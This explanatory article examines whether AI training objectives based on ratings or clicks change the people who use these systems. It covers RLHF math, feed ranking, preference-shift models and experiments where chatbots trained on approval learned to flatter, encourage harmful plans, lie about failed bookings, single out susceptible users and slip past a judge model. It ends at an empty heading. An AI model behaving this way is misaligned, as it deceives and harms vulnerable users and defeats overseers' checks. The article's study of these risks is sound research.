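# Do AI training objectives built on simplified models of human preferences change the people who use the systems?

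## What do training objectives assume about the people who use the system?

Chatbots and recommendation feeds are built with machine learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts its internal settings to raise a number called the training objective. For a chatbot, that number is often a prediction of how a person would rate an answer. For a feed, it may be a prediction of whether someone will click on a post or how long they will watch a video. Developers would rather measure whether people got what they wanted or benefited from the product, but they have no way to do so. They use a proxy, or measurable stand-in, such as a click for interest or a thumbs-up for help received. Treating a click as interest assumes a simple theory of the person who clicked.

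Training of this sort changes users only if the objective leads the system to act in ways that could influence people, and the people who encounter that behaviour change as a result. Researchers mostly test these two links separately, and a finding about one doesn't settle the other. For example, a chatbot may learn to flatter its users without changing any of them.

### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

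A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

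RLHF starts with people comparing answers. In a typical case from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of the course that goes with the book, the request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One reply explains it by Rayleigh scattering, the other by light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff", and a rater picks the first. Developers ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves.

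The developers then train a preference model, also called a reward model, on a large set of these choices. It takes a question and an answer and gives back a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. Equal scores give an even split, and a wider gap gives a more lopsided predicted vote. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

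In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, which is trained on several scores. They measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each score affects how the trained chatbot behaves.

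A system that simply maximises its expected score can end up always giving the reply that a small majority of raters prefers. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the only possible replies are a flattering one and a frank one. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering reply, the formula scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the frank one. This small gap reflects the close vote, but the system gains 0.41 each time it replaces a frank reply with a flattering one, so it ends up flattering 100% of the time, not 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a vote of 51 to 49.

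Developers soften this with regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Lambert describes the most popular version as of 2026, which subtracts from the score β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model's distribution of answers differs from the original's. With two possible replies, the odds of flattery under the best policy are the odds before training multiplied by (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/β.

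With β = 1 and a starting model that gave each reply half the time, the trained model flatters 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.5 it flatters 69% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 98%. The result also depends on the starting model, so one that already flattered 80% of the time ends up at 86% with β = 1.

Xiao and colleagues stress this last effect because no real language model starts from an even split. When they drew random pairs of answers from two small models, the models' odds between the two answers were very often close to all or nothing, while the preference model's odds were much more spread out. A penalty that rewards variety instead of closeness to the old model cut the mismatch with the preference model by 29% on one model and 41% on the other.

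Flattery every time is therefore a limiting case, and a real chatbot flatters less often. How much less depends on β and on the model the developers began with. But regularisation doesn't affect whether the score measured the right thing. A chatbot that exactly reproduces the 60/40 split still flatters six people in ten, and nobody has checked whether flattery helped any of them.

### How a feed learns from clicks

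A feed selects a few posts or videos from a huge stock to put at the top. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. X's documentation says the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the system ranks the posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. According to PPC Land, the actions with positive weights include liking, replying, clicking, watching a video and lingering on a post. Pressing "not interested", or blocking, muting or reporting an account, counts against a post.

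The weights Twitter chose for its ranking formula strongly affected how posts ranked, and they reflected a view of what users value. CSMaP, a research centre on social media at New York University, looked at an earlier release of Twitter's code, in which a note on the formula made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets. If the note is accurate, a 1% chance of drawing a reply added more to a post's score (0.27 points) than a 50% chance of drawing a like (0.25 points).

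In a feed, maximisation happens at a different stage than in a chatbot. The feed's model learns only to predict what people will do, and the ranking step then picks whatever has the highest predicted total. Some recommender systems also apply reinforcement learning to a whole sequence of recommendations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that the objective in these systems is the sum of engagement over time, with each click counted as a reward when it happens. Such an objective can contain an influence incentive, meaning that the system can score higher by changing the user.

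X's formula accounts for annoyance, since a block or a mute lowers a post's ranking, but it has no term for the regret of someone who watches a video to the end, presses nothing, and later regrets staying up to watch it.

### What the simplified person leaves out

A rating or a click can be a poor model of a person in several ways. It helps to consider these problems separately because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

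A preference model gives each answer one number, though people care about many things. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that this number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length together. Raters often mark how much better one answer is than another, from slightly better to much better, but most developers then discard that detail and keep only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

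Giving each answer a single score also rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C. Each gap in score is 0.405, so A must lead C by 0.81, and the formula predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. If most raters prefer C to A, no three scores can match all three results. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to people attending to different qualities in different comparisons, so accuracy may decide one pair and brevity the next. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), scores can fit perfectly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Raters' uneven attention generally breaks this condition, but developers still fit the formula.

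A preference model can overweight whatever the preferred answers had in common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if most of those answers were detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness on all questions, including those where neither is relevant.

Training also treats what a person prefers at one moment as what they prefer in general. A rating records what someone thought just after reading an answer, and a click records less than that. Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods for making AI act on people's preferences rely on the static-preference assumption, which is that what a person wants does not change while they use the system. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant, for health reasons, to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.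 A system with one fixed account of what Alice wants has no good way to tell whether to follow her earlier request or her later one.

The assumption can fail even among the paid raters. Lambert notes that their preferences may shift as they label more examples, but training treats the labels as independent. OpenAI acknowledged the broader problem after it withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning prone to unwarranted agreement and flattery. The company said in its announcement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

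Standard training pools all raters' comparisons and drops the record of who made which, so it can miss how a particular user differs from the average rater. Some raters give high marks freely and others rarely do, and *PEBS* (2026) argues that the pooled model ends up fitting an average rater who matches no actual one. The 60/40 vote on the business plan could come from raters who each lean slightly towards flattery, or from six people in ten who always want it and four who never do. A chatbot ought to treat those two populations quite differently, but their pooled votes look the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two answers at a time cannot recover the different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

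Finally, these objectives use approval as a stand-in for benefit. People can like an answer that does them no good, or like it for reasons they would not stand by. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that a habitual liking for, say, a familiar format fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly well, so a developer could not detect the problem from the fit. Suppose, with invented numbers for the business plan, that raters who weighed both replies with care would favour the frank one by 0.3 on the score scale, but a reflexive liking for warm phrasing adds 0.7 to the flattering one. The votes then favour the flattering reply by 0.4, which is the same 60/40 split as before, and the score ranks the wrong reply higher. OpenAI described a milder version of this in its account of the April update, writing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes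 favour more agreeable answers.

Any proxy also becomes less accurate as training optimises for it more strongly. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps rising while the performance developers care about eventually falls.

### Wellbeing as a proxy

Clicks and ratings miss so much that developers may want to train on wellbeing itself, and OpenAI already talks about giving weight to people's welfare. Wellbeing can't be measured directly either, so a developer would need a proxy for it, such as an answer to a survey question about life satisfaction or a mood rating at the end of a conversation.

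A survey score still reduces a person's whole life to one number, recorded at one moment. The score can also depend on how the questions are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which the wording and order of questions change people's answers, and in which people favour a medical treatment more when they are told its survival rate than when they are told the matching death rate.

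Even if happiness were recorded continuously, training on it could reward influence. Carroll and colleagues find this problem with the objective of making a person as happy as possible at each moment, judged by their own standards at that moment. An assistant trained for Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her to eat well. She would end up eating badly but contented, and would say she was contented on any survey, though she might have been appalled by this outcome when she first asked for help. A good survey may still track a person's welfare much better than a click does, but the score alone doesn't show whether Alice's life has improved or her standards have changed.

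### Four meanings of "reshape"

Claims that AI reshapes people run together changes that researchers would look for in different places.

| What changes | Example | Where a researcher would look |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the system | Someone who opened a chatbot twice a week now opens it every evening | Usage logs |
| Stated preferences or beliefs | Someone asks for more politics in their feed, or holds a firmer view on immigration | Surveys before and after |
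| Conduct towards other people | After a quarrel, someone decides not to apologise to a friend | Choices in an experiment, or reports from both sides |
| Wellbeing | Someone feels lonelier after a month of use | Repeated questionnaires, with the weaknesses described above |

One of these changes can happen without the others. A person may spend twice as long on a feed and keep the same opinions, or adopt a chatbot's view of a family argument without using it more often. Heavier use is the easiest change to measure because companies already log it, but on its own it is weak evidence of the other changes in the table.

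A change in any row also does not show that a system caused it, because preferences change without AI too. Kanwal and Tran collect the evidence. Values differ between generations, depending on the economic security people grew up with. Adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, and older adults care more about close relationships. Hunger makes people impatient. Choosing something can make people value it more afterwards, mostly when they had no strong view of it before. Even a feed that showed posts at random might therefore shift its users' tastes a little, through the posts they chose.

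A preference shift is any change over time in what a person wants, chooses or approves of. An induced shift is the part of that change that would not have happened without the system, or with a different one. A student who starts using a chatbot at eighteen will probably want different things at twenty-two. Working out how much of that change the chatbot caused requires a comparison with similar students who went through the same years without it, or who used a version with a different training objective.

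## Why would a system score higher by changing what users want?

A feed scored on clicks can raise its score by getting better at finding what people already like or by making people easier to please. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise either because it gets better at predicting or because its audience becomes more predictable. The developers wanted better predictions, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which change happened.

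To work out when changing people pays, one needs a model in which people can change. The usual theory behind training doesn't have one.

### A model in which the person can change

The standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives a number for each step. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward. The number of steps in that total is the optimisation horizon, H.

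There is only one reward function in this description and it never changes, which is the static-preference assumption in mathematical form. Carroll and colleagues drop it. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process is

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

As before, $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the states and actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything inside the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ now gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person too. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person may rate the same action highly in one state and badly in another.

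The model leaves open which of these reward functions the system should add up. Somebody has to decide, and ordinary training settles the matter without anyone discussing it. In a feed trained on engagement over time, each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective real-time reward:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

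The problem arises because the person's cognitive state, $\theta_t$, can change over time. Their state at step 5 depends partly on what the system did at steps 0 to 4, so the system's early actions help determine how the person will score it later.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who is in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state. Natural Bob scores the content at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at +100. We can set the score for doing nothing to natural Bob at 0.

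A system that does nothing throughout then totals 0. If it shows the content at every step, the first showing scores −100, because natural Bob is still the judge, and each of the remaining H − 1 showings scores +100:

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Influencing Bob loses 100 points over a horizon of one step, breaks even over two, gains 100 over three, and gains 2,800 over thirty. So under real-time reward, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, though he would have hated the idea at the start.

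The result doesn't depend much on doing nothing earning 0. Carroll and colleagues use the same structure in an example about an AI personal trainer, where doing nothing earns 10 points a step. Doing nothing then totals 10H over H steps, and influence still scores higher when H is 3 or more.

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. It covers any finite model with two cognitive states and no randomness, in which some action permanently moves the person from the original state to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the move once H is large enough. Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, but the reasoning is similar. The system loses reward once, when it changes the person, and gains reward at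 every later step. If a feed loses 1,000 points by annoying someone into a new habit and then earns 2 more points per step, it recovers the loss after 500 steps. With a larger loss or a smaller gain, recovery takes longer but still happens.

Someone committed to the real-time objective could accept all this and still say that Bob is better off, because if his scores are right, years of videos he enjoys make up for one bad evening. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument assumes natural Bob's points and influenced Bob's points are on the same scale and that adding them up makes sense. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. In the paper's example, a person in the original state gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and in the changed state gives 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states.

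Leaving this person alone for ten steps earns 50. The best policy under real-time reward instead influences them for the first nine steps, earning 0 once and then 20 eight times, and leaves them alone on the last step, earning 25, for a total of 185. The person objects to the influence both before and after they change, but the policy still earns more because they rate everything higher once changed. A system trained on real-time reward can therefore gain by making people more generous raters.

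A defender might also say that natural Bob got his score wrong, and that he would have rated the influence at −10,000 if he had known it would last. But if natural Bob can adjust his scores to get his way, influenced Bob can do the same, and neither has any reason to stop.

In the personal trainer example, Diana gives a nudge to exercise −100 when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. Once she is up and energised, she gives nudges +100, even for the times when she is tired. Many people would think the trainer should nudge her at least sometimes, but few would think the feed should influence Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two cases are mathematically identical, so no general rule based only on the scores can allow one and forbid the other. Deciding whether an influence is legitimate therefore requires a judgement from outside the model.

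### Scoring by what Bob wanted at the start

A natural repair is to ask Bob what he wants at the beginning and to score everything by that answer. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward:

$$U_{\mathrm{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The only change is that the subscript is now $\theta_0$ at every step. If Bob starts out natural, the system loses 100 points each time it shows him conspiracy content, however much he comes to like it. Doing nothing is the best policy at any horizon, so the system no longer has an incentive to convert him.

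If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is instead to show him the content at every step. If he later has second thoughts for reasons unrelated to the system, natural Bob's scores don't count, and the highest-scoring policy is to influence him back. This is lock-in, where a system keeps a person's preferences as they were when it learned them. Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, since he will probably ask for more of the same if the system has kept him in that state.

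Carroll and colleagues describe how this could happen with a therapy chatbot. The developers learn a model of one user's preferences while that user, Charlie, endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. They then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by this fixed model. The trained chatbot may well encourage those ways of thinking, even when Charlie would otherwise have begun to question them. Part of a good therapist's job, by contrast, is to change what the client approves of.

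Optimizing initial reward can even move people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. The policy that scores highest by that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Once he is a poet he dislikes it, at −10 per step by his new preferences, but the score counts only his original ambition. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this general kind and find that each can either lead to objectionable influence or leave the system doing almost nothing.

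### When does a system find the strategy?

So far we have considered only the policy that would score highest, but real training is imperfect, and a system may never find that policy. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden from one that would not. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. For Bob, we have shown only that the incentive is present.

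In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a recommender would learn user tampering, which means changing users' opinions as part of a policy for getting more engagement over the long run. They start from a causal diagram in which recommendations affect a user's opinions, the opinions affect what the user clicks on later, and the clicks determine the reward. A system that can find which opinions lead to more reward can therefore increase its reward by producing them.

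They use two students to explain why opinions need their own place in the diagram. Both students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because of an interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A designer could cut the path by hiding click histories from the system, but then the system could no longer learn which recommendations worked.

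Kasirzadeh and Evans also define a system as exploiting user tampering if its policy differs, in any situation, from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition tests only the system's behaviour and doesn't measure how much any user's preferences changed.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations in a row to one simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The "strong right" user is the mirror image, and two moderates and a centrist lie in between. Users change only when they see an article from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a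 limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which heavy exposure to the other side's content made people more polarised.

The system learned through Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. For the two left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles, which showed what type of user it had. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. These articles polarised them, so the system could then get more clicks by recommending left-wing articles. It tampered with every type of user except the centrist.

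In the simulation, shifting a user's preferences can produce more clicks than leaving them unchanged. If the strong left user's preferences stayed the same, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose it takes k right-wing articles to raise that user's click probability to the 75% limit. The expected total is then 0.1k + 0.75(30 − k), which is more than 12 as long as k is 16 or less. The system can therefore use more than half the session to shift the user's preferences and still get more clicks overall. In a session of five recommendations, it could use at most two.

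In the simulation, a standard learning method rewarded only for clicks found a roundabout strategy, with a stretch of deliberately poor recommendations in the middle. This doesn't show that real readers behave like the simulated users, because the polarisation rule was built into the simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans considered rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original interests, instead of the user's actual clicks. This is the initial-reward idea, and they see the same problem with it. Someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

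### Learners that look only one step ahead

A learner that adds up reward over 30 steps has many chances to discover tampering. Krueger and colleagues asked what happens when developers deliberately make the learner count only the reward of the current step. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and so prevents the collisions it warned about.

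One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The reward at each step depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

In one test, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more now but makes the next step a full point worse, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating stands in for influencing a user because it lowers the reward now and raises it later. A learner that counts only the current reward should always defect, which is what the designers want in this test. In a companion test, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes that guess worse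 but reduces the spread of the other number at the next step, which makes it easier to guess.

Learners with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine learning systems. It trains many learners side by side, and every few steps it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to their settings. Each learner's objective still counted only its current reward, but with large populations the learners often failed by sacrificing current reward for later gain. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores by the time of the comparison, so the procedure copied them.

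The effect also appeared without any such selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with future rewards set to count for nothing, and in three of five runs it still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. A learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly gets two of the rewards in the table, 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −1/2 for defecting after defecting. Its average reward for cooperating can then be about as high as its average for defecting, although defecting is better in any given round. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will act as if only the current round mattered.

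They repeated the comparison in a simulated news feed. Seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in that topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster and typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a weak system might pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

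Krueger and colleagues designed users' interests in this simulation to shift even without population-based training, which only increased the shift. The collapse to a single type also shows that an audience can look more extreme on average because moderate users leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's sacrifices benefit the next one. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some runs with few learners and very frequent comparisons, where cooperation reached 20%. It did not work in the news simulation.

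### Do short conversations remove the incentive?

The obvious objection for chatbots is that they don't have long horizons. In standard RLHF, the preference model scores one answer, and what happens to the user next week doesn't affect the score. With a horizon of one step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points, so this training should give a chatbot no incentive to change its users.

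The objection is right about slow influence that raises the score only after several steps. Carroll and colleagues agree that standard RLHF is close to a one-step objective if each answer counts as a step. In 2024 they did not know of training on users' ratings across whole conversations as a common practice, though they thought it possible. They also note that the raters are often not the users, in which case the direct incentive is to influence the raters.

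But a rater judges an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have changed what they want. Carroll and colleagues call this final reward, because the person scores everything that came before from their last cognitive state. Under final reward, the system can score higher by influencing Bob in a single step. It shows him the content, he becomes influenced, and influenced Bob then rates being shown it +100, against 0 for doing nothing. The initial −100 drops out because natural Bob's evaluation isn't counted.

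They think that RLHF resembles this objective if each word or piece of a word counts as a step. An answer can win over a rater while being read, by flattering, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change, since only the rater's opinion of one answer changes, over a minute or so. The argument is a good reason to expect sycophancy from short-horizon training, but a much weaker reason to expect the user to be any different a month later.

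Clickbait influences users in a single step, but its effects do last. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a misleading headline earns a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed, which lowers later rewards. A system with a horizon of one always chooses the clickbait, while a longer horizon leads it to stop because those lower rewards now count toward its total. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A system with a one-step objective also won't influence Bob, but if he arrives already influenced, it will keep showing him the content because each showing earns +100 immediately.

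No horizon is safe in general. A longer one makes more kinds of influence possible and leaves more time for them to raise the score, but it also counts long-term damage. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one step, the system can't influence the person. With two to five steps it can, but it scores higher by doing nothing. Influence scores higher with six to fifteen steps, and doing nothing scores higher again from sixteen onwards because the points from influence keep falling. Developers of real products don't have these numbers, and the same change of horizon may remove clickbait while making it worthwhile for the system to build a compulsive habit.

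A system can also change people when doing so doesn't raise its score. The chatbot from section 1 flatters people about their business plans because raters preferred flattering answers. Its users may come away with too high an opinion of their plans, and perhaps less patience with frank friends, though the score depends on neither. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and they say an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every best policy under it changes the person in this sense. That definition deliberately includes side effects. The chatbot has no influence incentive in the narrower sense, where changing the user is itself a way to score higher.

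Some researchers expect accidental effects on users to be milder than effects that raise the score, since nothing pushes them to grow. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one can rely on this, and point to a simulated recommender where it doesn't hold. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that hiding an incentive from a learner doesn't necessarily prevent the behaviour, which may still occur by chance. Inspecting the training objective therefore can't show that a chatbot doesn't influence people.

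A system trained to choose one step at a time may still act as if it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube in 2016, which chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. The first model learns from sessions in which an older system picked the later videos. Once the company deploys that model, new sessions reflect its picks, and a model retrained on them makes predictions that assume better choices later in the session. Repeating this is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure, and with accurate enough predictions it reaches the same policy as planning the whole session from the start. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective planning horizon of such a system is the longest one in any metric it optimises.

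The same reasoning applies to choosing between finished chatbots. Suppose a company trains several versions on ratings of single answers, gives each to a sample of users, and releases the one whose users come back most often after a month. Each version has a horizon of one answer, but the company selects among them with a horizon of a month, much as population-based training added a longer horizon in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. If one version happens to make people more dependent on it, the company will tend to release that version. Finding a chatbot's horizon therefore requires knowing which figures its developer looks at before a release as well as its training objective.

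The strength of this pressure is less clear. In the experiments, failures were more common with large populations and frequent comparisons, and a company that compares a few versions a few times a year selects much more weakly. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Krueger and colleagues show a chatbot developer choosing releases by retention. Real recommenders also filter and reorder their choices for variety, and long-term effects on users are hard to predict accurately. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet studied how much such complications reduce a system's ability to influence people.

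## Do chatbots trained on approval learn to influence users?

Bob and the simulated news readers show that a system can gain by changing people, but not that a chatbot would learn to do it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training real language models to earn a thumbs-up. Companies have good reasons to train on such ratings, since users supply them for free and they contain information about what each user likes.

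### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who marked some conversations as especially good and others as especially bad. A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it can learn from a rating of a single answer, whereas standard RLHF needs two answers to the same question to compare. Each new round started with the updated model, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

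Other language models simulated the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied them in the fourth, where Llama was not realistic enough. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 128,000 opening situations. Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with tips on how |
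| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The wording of a question gives away the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

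Before training, the model gave few harmful replies outside the advice setting, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour in the table appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion adjustable parameters.

The four settings differ in whether the chatbot gains by changing users. In therapy talk and on politics, users already know what they want to hear, so the chatbot can get a thumbs-up by agreeing. This is sycophancy, and it would be rewarded equally if users could not change. In the advice setting, the user is undecided. If the user goes ahead with the harmful action, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore scores higher by changing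 what the user does. This is an influence incentive in the narrow sense, over a horizon of only two steps. It is the closest a language model comes to Bob in these experiments, though Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, since theory predicts that longer horizons make more kinds of influence worthwhile. Training became unstable, and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so the experiment leaves the prediction about long horizons untested in chatbots.

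### Singling out the susceptible users

Few real people in a therapy-like conversation would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users in the therapy setting into two groups. One group gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged their harmful plans, while the other rewarded proper advice. The users' background descriptions contained hints about which group they belonged to, with the first described as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

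When only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' plans and still gave sound advice to almost everyone else. The result held when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible, so the exact hint mattered little.

Training can lead a chatbot to treat a small group of users differently because doing so still raises its ratings. Suppose 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice and 2 prefer encouragement, and each gives one point for the kind of reply they prefer and none for the other. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 points, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and telling the two groups apart and giving each the reply it prefers earns 100. Once the chatbot gives sound advice to the 98, it can raise its score only by encouraging the other 2, and training that runs until the ratings stop rising can teach it to do so.

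Standard safety tests often missed the problem. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Many models scored about the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. The benchmark questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A developer could look for it by reading conversations like those used in training, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have them.

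Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to each round, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which the judge mostly let through. In therapy talk, the chatbot could still become consistently harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the judge had passed as harmless.

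Williams and colleagues also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often proposed deceiving the user for the same reason. Earlier research had shown that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether the model intended to manipulate people.

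The main limit of this evidence is that no real person used these chatbots. The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harm, so the results show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly behave this way, since people like validation and often rate a reply before they have experienced its consequences. They also cite a study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on raters' approval can teach a model to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions. That study supports the link from objective to system behaviour, in settings with lower stakes. Testing the therapy conversations on real users would be expensive and probably unethical.

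### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

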